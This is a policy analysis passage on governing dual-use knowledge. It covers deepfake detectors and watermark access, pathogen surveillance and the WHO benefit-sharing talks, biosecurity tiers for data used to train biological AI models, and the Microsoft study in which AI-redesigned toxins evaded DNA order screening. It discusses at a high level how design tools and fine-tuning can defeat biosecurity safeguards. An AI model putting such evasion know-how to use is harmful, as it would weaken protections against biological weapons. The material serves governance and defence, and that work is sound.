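*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) repeated the comparison with fakes that people had actually encountered in 2024. The collection includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites in 52 languages. The researchers measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. The AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with earlier tests. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, so falls of this size remove most of a detector's advantage over guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

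One reason for the gap is that test collections go out of date. According to *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), most still consist of images from an older type of generator and face-swapped videos. Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, responded with a collection of more than 50,000 items. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues published the work in March 2026 as *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*. That June, the experts who wrote the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content still judged classifiers too immature to meet the law's requirements.

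A weak detector can do more harm than no detector. If it labels a fake video as real, the forger can present the result as proof. If it labels a real video as fake, the person shown in the video has an excuse to dismiss it.

When fakes are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. Suppose a platform checks a million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, with a detector that correctly classifies 90% of fakes and 90% of genuine videos. It flags 900 fakes and 99,900 genuine videos, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of genuine videos, about half the flags would be correct. The original detector is much more useful to a journalist who checks only suspicious clips. If half of those are fake, nine flags in ten are correct. Bengio and colleagues found only limited systematic data on how common harmful AI-generated content is, so the real proportion of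 fakes is uncertain.

### Detection outside rich countries

Classifiers work best on material similar to their training data, which comes disproportionately from rich countries. They are less reliable on languages and faces that are rare in that data. They also struggle with video that messaging apps have compressed, because compression destroys some of the fine detail they rely on. WITNESS has seen these failures in cases that journalists and activists sent to its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. EU DisinfoLab's *Are AI detection tools effective?* describes the force as a service that connects fact-checkers, journalists and civil society groups with detection experts.

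The service avoids much of the detection dilemma because a fact-checker receives an expert's judgement about one file without getting the tools behind it. Similarly, a software maintainer can receive a list of bugs without access to the model that found them. A forger would have to fool people who can ask where the file came from. But experts need time and cannot handle every suspicious clip in an election campaign.

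In April 2025 WITNESS used the same cases to write *TRIED*, a standard for detectors (Anlen and Wojciak, 2025). *TRIED* sets out what a detector needs to be useful in practice, whereas the collection built with Microsoft tests only whether a detector gives the right answer. *TRIED* traces failures to poor explanations, unfairness, lack of access and a poor fit with local conditions. For example, an editor who receives a score of "73% likely fake" may not know whether the detector has ever been tested on the speaker's language.

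Restricting access can make this inequality worse. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that unless someone pays for organisations to vet users in poorer countries, people there may have almost no access. They also acknowledge that open release could leave everyone with a useless detector. They propose outside funding for vetting, training and forensic services. This would help only if the detectors also become more accurate on local material, which requires examples from those countries.

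### What Google and OpenAI have released

Google opened its SynthID detector in stages. It announced the watermark in August 2023 and at first kept the detector for internal use. In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a website for early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. The site could highlight which parts of a file probably carried the watermark. In the tests on text, this kind of detailed answer helps attackers most. Late that year, Google let anyone check images in its Gemini app, and in May 2026 it began adding checks to its search engine. According to Search Engine Journal, Google limited a broader detection service for software developers to selected partners.

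OpenAI also moved from restricted to public access, but changed methods. In 2024 it offered an image classifier as a research preview. In May 2026 it adopted SynthID for images and launched a public tool that checks for SynthID marks and C2PA records (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It added audio in July, and in October extended its marking work to text in the EU. In December the checker accepted images, audio files and PDFs, but could recognise only material from OpenAI's own tools.

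OpenAI's tool draws no conclusion when it finds no mark, so it doesn't certify fakes from other generators as real. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Google's Gemini checks for a watermark but also uses "its own reasoning" to answer. Users may give the chatbot's guess as much weight as a watermark, which is far stronger evidence.

Both companies became more open even though researchers were still finding ways to remove watermarks. Openness makes sense if the main aim is to identify material from ordinary users, who seldom try to hide its origin. Watermarking is much less useful against a hostile government, which can use a generator that adds no mark. By July 2026, Google's partners on AI transparency also included Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). If many companies use SynthID,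 one detector can cover more material, but a successful attack may also affect more of it.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. It also covers companies based elsewhere if people use their systems' output in the EU. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

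The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. Signatories generally have to add both a signed record and a watermark to images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt.

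The Code also requires companies to provide a detector, normally for free. The general public must be able to check any material it may see. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get free access with no limit on requests. Companies may restrict the less reliable tools, namely classifiers and detectors for text watermarks, to verified experts until better ones exist.

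This is close to the tiered access that Leibowicz and colleagues proposed. The one large difference is that they wanted to limit how often even trusted users could query a detector, because unlimited queries let an attacker with a stolen account test many fakes. The Code relies instead on security measures to protect access. It does require companies to supply a signed copy of a result on request, with a timestamp and a hash of the file, so a court can confirm which file the company checked and when.

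By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detection systems work together, for example through a standard interface or a shared service, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). At present, someone with an unfamiliar image may have to try each company's checker. The Code asks companies to offer detection in the EU and creates no such duty elsewhere, though people in other countries benefit when a company releases one checker worldwide, as Google and OpenAI have largely done for images.

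### Dismissing evidence and tracing authors

A government can use a detector against the people it was meant to protect. Officials accused of abuses can cite a false alarm as proof that a genuine video is fake, or dismiss the video because it lacks a signed record. In 2023 a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu said that leaked recordings of him were fabricated. Experts consulted through WITNESS's service judged at least one of them authentic. Independent experts can partly counter such claims, because an official can't choose the detector or hide an unfavorable result. Under the Code, companies should also state whether a result comes from a watermark, a signed record or a classifier, so that people can judge how much weight to give it.

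Watermarks could also reveal who made something. The SynthID version that Gowal and colleagues tested can hold 136 bits in an image, enough for about 10⁴¹ different labels. A company could use them to give every user or image a separate number, and a government could then demand the name of the person who made a satirical picture. The company decides whether its watermark identifies the user, and users can't easily check. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark for text from Claude does not encode the customer's identity or the prompt. The Code encourages companies to keep private information out of signed records, and requires any optional logs of AI output to respect the protection of journalists' sources.

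Checking a file can expose people too, because a reporter who uploads a confidential video has to trust the company with it. Under the Code, companies should use uploads only for detection, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and delete them immediately afterwards. A detector that runs on the reporter's computer would avoid the upload, but a forger with a copy of the detector could then test as many fakes as they liked without anyone noticing.

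## Outbreak surveillance and pathogen data

Sharing outbreak surveillance is less risky than sharing a deepfake detector when the outbreak is natural, because a virus can't study the system that detects it, as a forger can. Persuading countries to share what they find has been harder, because a country that reports a new disease can lose trade and tourism and get little in return. Some data about dangerous viruses could also help someone make a worse one.

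### How biosurveillance works

*Biosurveillance* is the routine search for signs of an outbreak. Hospitals send laboratories samples from patients whose illness they can't explain. Sewage testing covers everyone connected to the sewer, including people who never see a doctor. Testing travellers can reveal what is spreading in countries that do little testing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began collecting nasal swabs from volunteers at airports in 2021 and later added wastewater from aircraft.

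Most laboratory tests look for particular known pathogens, so they can miss a new one. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample instead. A machine reads millions of short fragments. Software then removes those from people or harmless microbes and compares the rest with databases of known pathogens. Viruses usually make up a tiny part of the sample, so finding a rare one takes a lot of sequencing, which is expensive.

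AI helps with the fragments that don't closely match any known sequence. A model trained on known genomes may recognise a distant relative of a known virus. Other tools look for signs of engineering, such as genetic material from one organism inside the genome of another. Software can also flag a sequence that becomes more common every week, even if nobody knows what it is. Specialists have to check the results because all these tools raise false alarms.

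The system becomes more valuable as more countries take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that infections double every week from a single case and that an outbreak is equally likely to start in any of 100 countries. Countries in the system detect an outbreak after four weeks, at 16 infections. Outbreaks elsewhere go unnoticed for eight weeks, until there are 256 infections. With 50 countries taking part, the average outbreak has reached 136 infections when it is detected. With 90 countries the average is 40, and with all 100 it is 16. Adding the last ten countries cuts the average by more than half, because outbreaks in those ten account for most of the average of 40.

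The AI also improves when more countries contribute data. *AI-powered analysis of viral metagenomic sequencing data for rapid outbreak investigation* warns that models trained on biased data can miss pathogens circulating in regions with little surveillance.

### Indonesia and South Africa

By early 2007, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. For decades, countries had sent flu samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed suitable viruses to vaccine makers free of charge. Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. It expected rich countries to buy most of the supply at prices it couldn't afford. International law required governments to report outbreaks but did not clearly require them to hand over samples.

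Withholding the samples made it harder for everyone to track how the virus was changing, but it gave Indonesia bargaining power. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, companies that use the flu network help pay for it and promise WHO a share of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic. The framework covers only physical samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, but companies can now design a vaccine from a genetic sequence alone, as they did for COVID-19.

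South Africa shared its data promptly and suffered for it. Its scientists reported a new COVID-19 variant, later named Omicron, to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days, Britain, the United States, the EU and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing the country for being good at sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before the bans began, so the variant had already reached Europe. Fewer flights also threatened the supply of chemicals that South African laboratories needed to keep sequencing.

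The two cases weaken the incentive to report in different ways. Indonesia would have lost little by sharing but saw no reward for it, while South Africa was harmed directly by travel bans, which governments imposed despite WHO's advice against blanket bans. Suppose a prompt report is worth 2 to the country that makes it and 100 to everyone else, but the resulting travel bans cost that country 10, so it loses 8 by reporting. Other countries could pay it anything between 8 and 100, and everyone would be better off than if it had stayed silent, but no such payment exists.

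Individual scientists face similar pressures. A Shanghai laboratory published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020 without official permission, and the authorities closed it for "rectification" the next day.

Completely open databases can reduce how much data people share, partly because people fear consequences such as travel bans. *Community-led standards for global wastewater-based infectious disease surveillance* notes that the main public archives accept raw sequences only if anyone may reuse them, which can be inappropriate when reuse might lead to such bans. Scientists may also hold data back until they have published their own analysis. Databases such as GISAID, which set conditions on use, have led many countries to share assembled virus genomes, but there is no equivalent for wastewater data.

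### The Pandemic Agreement

According to WHO, its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. It extends the bargain made for flu to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make for the disease. They would donate at least half of that share, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices.

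None of this is in force. The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and WHO says countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until that annex is complete. In May 2026 the members extended the talks by a year. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported in November that nine rounds since July 2025 had produced no deal, though negotiators described substantial progress. More rounds will follow in January, February and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target for finishing.

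The two main proposals have much in common. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes a "federated" model from the Africa Group and a "hybrid" model from the EU. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. Both would give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it, so that people could trace where the data came from.

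The Africa Group and the EU disagree about who should control the data. In the Africa Group's model, samples and raw data stay with the country or region that supplied them. A manufacturer must accept that supplier's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). The EU's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with different kinds of access for different users. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that requiring full contracts from everyone from the start of research could slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

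Negotiators also disagree about timing. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports for the advocacy group Third World Network that many countries, especially richer ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, since a virus found in remote wildlife may pose no immediate danger to people. Some developing countries will not accept a duty to share unless they receive products during the early stages of an outbreak. Vaccines that arrive only after WHO has declared a pandemic emergency may come too late for the country where the outbreak began.

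Indonesia still makes the argument it made in 2007. In November it spoke for the Group for Equity, a bloc of 33 countries that includes Brazil, China and India, and said no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

Some critics of the plan want to secure the same benefits in a different way. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that control over data gives countries little leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and that restrictions hinder the research needed for vaccines. He wants governments to enforce benefit-sharing when they authorise and buy the products. Companies can't avoid that step, but his proposal would work only if countries with large markets used their power to help poorer ones. Pakistan, speaking for its region, responded to the point about leverage by saying that countries share faster when they can see what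 they get in return.

The largest absentee is the United States, which left WHO in January 2026. An American manufacturer could still sign a contract with WHO, but the US government would not have promised to let the doses leave the country. The US government has also offered African governments bilateral health agreements in which it asks for pathogen samples, and this could weaken the African governments' position in the talks. Eleven countries, including Russia, Italy and Iran, abstained when a committee voted on the agreement in 2025.

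Even if the annex is finished, it would mostly solve only the problem Indonesia faced. A share of vaccines rewards a country for sending samples, but it doesn't protect the next country in South Africa's position from travel bans.

### The H5N1 experiments

The case for withholding biological knowledge is strongest for knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which changes to watch for.

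In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. In 2005, the board had supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, which *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* calls a landmark case of dual-use concerns about open genomic data.

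The plan was to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody had a system for deciding who qualified. Export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it hard for the US government to create one. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

The board reversed itself at the end of March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier's new version made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died from the virus, and officials had told the board that the results would help surveillance. Both papers appeared in full within three months, though the Dutch government first made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

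A third of the board still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, so the reversal was not a finding that publication was safe. Nobody is known to have misused either paper, but a rare and severe harm may take much longer to appear. A list of worrying mutations also helps only if countries sequence their samples quickly and share the results, and critics pointed out that few were doing so for bird flu.

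### Restricting data used to train AI

AI has reopened this dispute because some models learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text. The developers of two leading biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3, left certain viral sequences out of the training data. Evo 2's team said it wanted to prevent people from using the model to develop bioweapons, according to Euronews (2026).

Leaving pathogen data out of a model's training limits what the model can do, but someone else can add the data later. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models trained without data on certain viruses did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The AI Security Institute,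 a British government body, reached a similar conclusion about protein models in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). It found that filtering removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that further training could restore the removed ability. A developer who releases a model's weights therefore relies on the missing data being hard to get.

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on such data after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues then proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels:

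| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, subject to logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade tests | Users with a verified identity |
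| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance |

Most biological data would stay at level 0. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work inside a *trusted research environment*, where they send their programs to the data and can take away only results that have passed a safety check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. The advisory board had no such system in 2012. The rules would cover only new data, which scientists would classify before collecting it. In the H5N1 dispute, by contrast, the board had to decide about finished papers whose results other scientists already knew.

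Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the proposal, as saying that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but nobody should post it where downloads are untraceable. Tiered access would complement other barriers, such as the checks companies run before making DNA to order.

### Objections to the tiers

Supporters of open science worry most about delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but examines how it would have applied in early 2020. Scientists published the virus's genome on 10 January, and within weeks others were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Vaccine designers used this work before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Much of the work would probably have fallen into level 3 or 4.

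The proposal's supporters would lift the restrictions during an outbreak. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a related article in *Science*, suggests that expert panels could make that decision. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread, and a panel might not yet have met. An automatic exception, for example one that begins when a country reports an unexplained outbreak to WHO, would be faster, but it would also release dangerous data during some outbreaks that turned out to be minor.

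Scientists have reason to doubt that committees will decide quickly who can use pathogen data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that US panels controlling access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that researchers have found some of their decisions arbitrary. They propose fixed deadlines, a right of appeal and an independent Pathogen Data Board to write clear rules. Secure computing is also expensive, so they want public money to build a system that small laboratories can use.

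The tiers may also restrict the wrong data. They are based on the assumption that an AI model needs laboratory measurements to learn what makes a virus dangerous, but some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that becomes common, most of the danger would lie in level 1, which includes the ordinary viral sequences that surveillance networks produce every day. Tight limits on those sequences would harm public health far more than limits on laboratory measurements. Controls in one country also achieve little if a laboratory elsewhere publishes similar data openly.

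The Africa Group's model for the Pandemic Agreement would create some of the same controls, but its purpose is to make companies pay. Users would have to identify themselves, accept conditions and work with the data where it is stored. The system could therefore also record who is studying dangerous viruses, though it would need separate checks on what they intend to do.

### Police access and the limits of detection

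Governments can repurpose health data for policing. Singapore's ministers had said that only contact tracers would use data from the country's COVID-19 tracing system. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that police could obtain it too, and parliament then limited this to investigations of serious crimes. Police in the Chinese city of Zhongshan have used traces of drugs in sewage to help find and arrest a drug manufacturer. People who expect this kind of use may avoid tests or give false information, which makes disease harder to detect.

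Metagenomic sequencing adds to the privacy risk because it can read a patient's own DNA along with any virus. Laboratories can reduce this risk by deleting human sequences before sharing the data. This makes the data safer to send abroad, since a foreign government can't search human sequences it never received. Sewage from a whole city mixes DNA from so many people that identifying one of them is hard, but a sample from a single building offers less protection.

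Every surveillance system has limits on what it can detect, how often it collects samples and which places it covers. Someone planning a deliberate release could use those details to judge what the system would miss. But if these details were kept completely secret, health officials couldn't tell whether a negative result means that a disease is absent or that the system couldn't have found it. Agencies can publish alerts and general measures of performance while sharing the detailed limits only with the officials who need them.

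## The AI-found gap in DNA order screening

Outbreak surveillance can only find a disease that is already spreading. Companies that make DNA to order can act earlier by refusing to produce the genetic material for a dangerous virus or toxin. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI could redesign a toxin so that the companies' screening software no longer recognised it. The researchers kept this private while the software's makers worked on a fix, and some of the details are still restricted.

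### How companies check orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a DNA company and receive the DNA within days. Some genes carry instructions for making toxic proteins, so the company first runs the order through screening software, which looks for the closest match in a large database. If that match is a *sequence of concern*, usually one from a known pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order for review. Companies also check who the customer is, but in *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) consider this an independent safeguard, not a replacement for checking the sequence.

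Companies began screening DNA orders in the late 2000s, partly because someone had bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 from a commercial supplier that did not vet the order properly (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, set common rules for its members, but joining was voluntary. Companies also drew up their own lists of dangerous sequences, so they could reach different decisions about the same order (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

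This kind of screening measures how similar two sequences are, but the resulting protein's function is what matters. Sequence and function are usually linked in nature. AI design tools, which scientists use to develop medicines and industrial enzymes, can propose a protein with an unfamiliar sequence that may still work like the original. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

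Flagging weaker matches would catch more redesigned proteins, but it would also stop more harmless orders. If a company receives 100,000 harmless orders and its software flags 0.1% of them, specialists have 100 to review. At 1%, they have 1,000, and customers wait longer.

### What the study tested

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann first asked DNA companies, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to screen redesigned versions of one toxin. Almost all the versions passed. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening tools, then tried 10,000 versions on his own software. It caught almost none, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) in The Tech, a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

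The full study, published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, tested four screening tools on more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 dangerous proteins. In an earlier version, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that some of the tools could not reliably detect the redesigned proteins at first. After updates, the tools detected an average of 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original.

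The researchers designed the proteins on computers and made none of them, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Designs that look right on a computer often fail in the laboratory. The study therefore shows that the software had a gap, but not that anyone could have used it to make a working weapon. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both still work and evade the updated software.

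The updated software also did fairly well on a harder test. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that two of the four tools performed well without further changes and that newer versions of the other two improved. But they expect any check based on similarity to become less effective as design tools get better. They want software that predicts what a protein does, but no version is ready for companies to use.

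Google DeepMind is trying to help screeners in a different way, by watermarking AI-designed proteins. Its SynthID Bio, which NTI describes in *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, is an early demonstration. A watermark helps only if the designer used a tool that adds one.

### Fixing the gap before publishing it

Eric Horvitz and Wittmann dated their first report 27 October 2023, according to Horvitz's project page. Horvitz was preparing for a workshop on AI safety and protein design that month. Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity work at the White House National Security Council, came to the workshop, looked at the paper and advised him not to distribute it.

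The researchers then had to decide whom to tell. They asked Microsoft's security staff how software companies handle a zero-day, and modelled their response on the emergency teams that coordinate fixes for software flaws. Beal suggested including anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because secrecy could keep little from them. Shevlane and Dafoe's test for publication gives the same answer.

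The screening firms rewrote their software while Microsoft's researchers kept generating new sequences to test it. Once the updates were in use, the researchers spent weeks discussing with government agencies and biosecurity specialists what they could safely publish. *Science* rejected their first submission because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the detail needed to reproduce the work could also help attackers.

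They resolved this by giving the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which decides who may see them. Horvitz arranged an endowment to pay for this. *Science* had never before accepted such an arrangement for a paper.

The process resembles coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, with two large differences:

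| | A typical software flaw | The DNA screening gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears first | The software's maker | DNA companies, screening firms and US officials |
| Deadline for publication | Often 90 days | None |
| When the public learns of it | After a fix or the deadline | After the fix: a preprint in December 2024, then the *Science* paper |
| Technical details | Usually public in the end | Still restricted |

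The lack of a deadline did little harm here because the screening firms were part of the team and wanted a fix. A deadline would matter more with a company that preferred to ignore the problem, as some software makers did before researchers began setting deadlines.

There is good reason to keep the details restricted even after the fix because, unlike a browser patch, which makes the browser safe from the flaw it removes, the updated screening tools protect only against orders sent to companies that use them. The same details could also help someone create new designs that the tools have not been tested on. The harm can reach far beyond a company that failed to update, because a pathogen can spread across borders.

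### Deciding who may see the data

IBBIS sorts the material by how dangerous it is, from summaries to the software that produced the designs. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The American advisory board lacked such a system during the H5N1 dispute.

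Other work has since used the arrangement as a model. IBBIS also holds the data from the 2026 follow-up, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes an NTI proposal to grant access to biological AI tools based on each tool's risk.

A committee in Geneva is easier for many countries to accept than one in Washington or at Microsoft. IBBIS had already based its free screening tool, the Common Mechanism, in Switzerland so that it would not seem tied to one country's system, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. But the committee must still decide whom to trust. It can check a scientist at a famous university fairly easily. A small DNA company in a country with no screening rules may need the data more, yet have no biosafety officer or regulator to vouch for it. An applicant at a state laboratory could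 be honest and still have to hand the material to the government.

Publishing the criteria, explaining refusals and including reviewers from several regions would make the decisions easier to trust, but would not settle a case in which one government regards a laboratory as a threat and another regards it as a legitimate research institute.

Nobody can say how long custody should last. Details are usually released once everyone has installed the fix, but that may never happen while some companies do not screen at all. Keeping the details secret could also stop being useful if better AI tools let many more people reproduce the work. IBBIS's arrangement allows material to be released once the danger has fallen, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Regular reviews would also help, because a custodian has little to gain from releasing something that might later cause harm, while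 excessive caution harms the scientists who lose access.

### Screening without revealing the list

IBBIS restricts information about how screening can fail, while SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation in Switzerland, restricts the list of dangerous sequences. SecureDNA offers DNA companies free screening, using a method that cryptographers in the United States, Europe and China helped to design.

In simplified form, the company's computer converts each stretch of an order into a number x and raises it to a secret random power r. The arithmetic is of a kind that nobody can feasibly reverse. The company sends the result to SecureDNA's key servers, which raise it to a secret power k of their own and send it back:

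x → xʳ → xʳᵏ

The company then removes r, which leaves xᵏ, and sends that to a database. The database stores every dangerous sequence y in the same scrambled form, yᵏ, so it can find a match without receiving the order itself. The company learns only whether there was a match. Several servers each hold part of k, so breaking into one is not enough to unscramble the list.

This lets a biotechnology firm have its orders screened without showing a foreign organisation what it is developing, and it lets SecureDNA add a newly recognised danger to the list without announcing it. Hiding these additions is the main benefit of keeping the list secret, because the genomes of the best-known pathogens are public and anyone could guess that they are on it.

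Wheeler, Carter and colleagues emphasise that the Common Mechanism's developers, by contrast, work openly and with many partners, so a company can inspect the tool and run it on its own computers. Openness makes errors easier to find and may reassure a government that distrusts foreign software. With a secret list, a company has to trust whoever maintains it, and a scientist whose order is wrongly blocked may find the decision hard to challenge. The list's operator also has to know who its users are and limit their requests, because every answer reveals something about the list, as a deepfake detector's answers do about the detector.

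Hiding the list does not solve the problem Microsoft found. A list can include predicted variants of a dangerous protein, but both open and secret screening tools still need better ways to judge designs unlike anything on it.

### Where screening is voluntary or absent

A fix for screening software protects people everywhere, so there is little reason to withhold it from companies in rival countries. Getting companies to use it is harder. Zakaria and colleagues cite an IBBIS map on which only 69 of more than 700 known DNA providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so, and the 69 include some of the largest providers, so the share of orders that are screened may be higher than one in ten.

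Screening DNA orders requires software and specialists, so companies that do it can be slower and more expensive than competitors that don't. Many countries have never considered the matter. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers told IBBIS that the providers they used did little or no screening, largely because few governments had clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues want such countries to start with basic sequence and customer checks. They worry that if rich countries make protection against AI-designed proteins the minimum standard, companies elsewhere will give up on screening altogether.

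Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Union has proposed mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect lawmakers to adopt the proposal in 2027. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms. China and India have no national policy, though large Chinese companies such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech have joined the industry consortium and say they screen orders. Mistrust between China and the United States makes it harder to exchange warnings about suspicious customers. Companies often need these warnings to notice someone who has already been refused elsewhere.

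### The American rules of November 2026

The United States tied research funding to screening in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days. In a June 2026 letter that cited the Microsoft-led study, Senator Jon Ossoff's office asked whether the replacement existed. The same month, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in calling for a law requiring screening, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

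The White House published the new policy on 5 November. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, instead of letting companies vouch for themselves. New benchtop machines will have to refuse jobs that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

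The government will also publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program notes in *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Buyers need that list to comply, but it would also make it easier for criminals to find companies that don't screen. IFP, a US think tank, argued in June that screening by about 80% of companies could greatly reduce the risk, provided that criminals can't tell which companies are in the other 20%. If the software caught 97% of dangerous orders, a criminal who picked a company at random would face a 78% chance of detection (0.80 × 0.97). In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) include uncertainty about which companies screen among their goals for 2030. The list wouldn't remove that uncertainty completely, because a company that is not on it may still screen.

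Privately funded buyers are exempt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work, according to Wang Fang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting.

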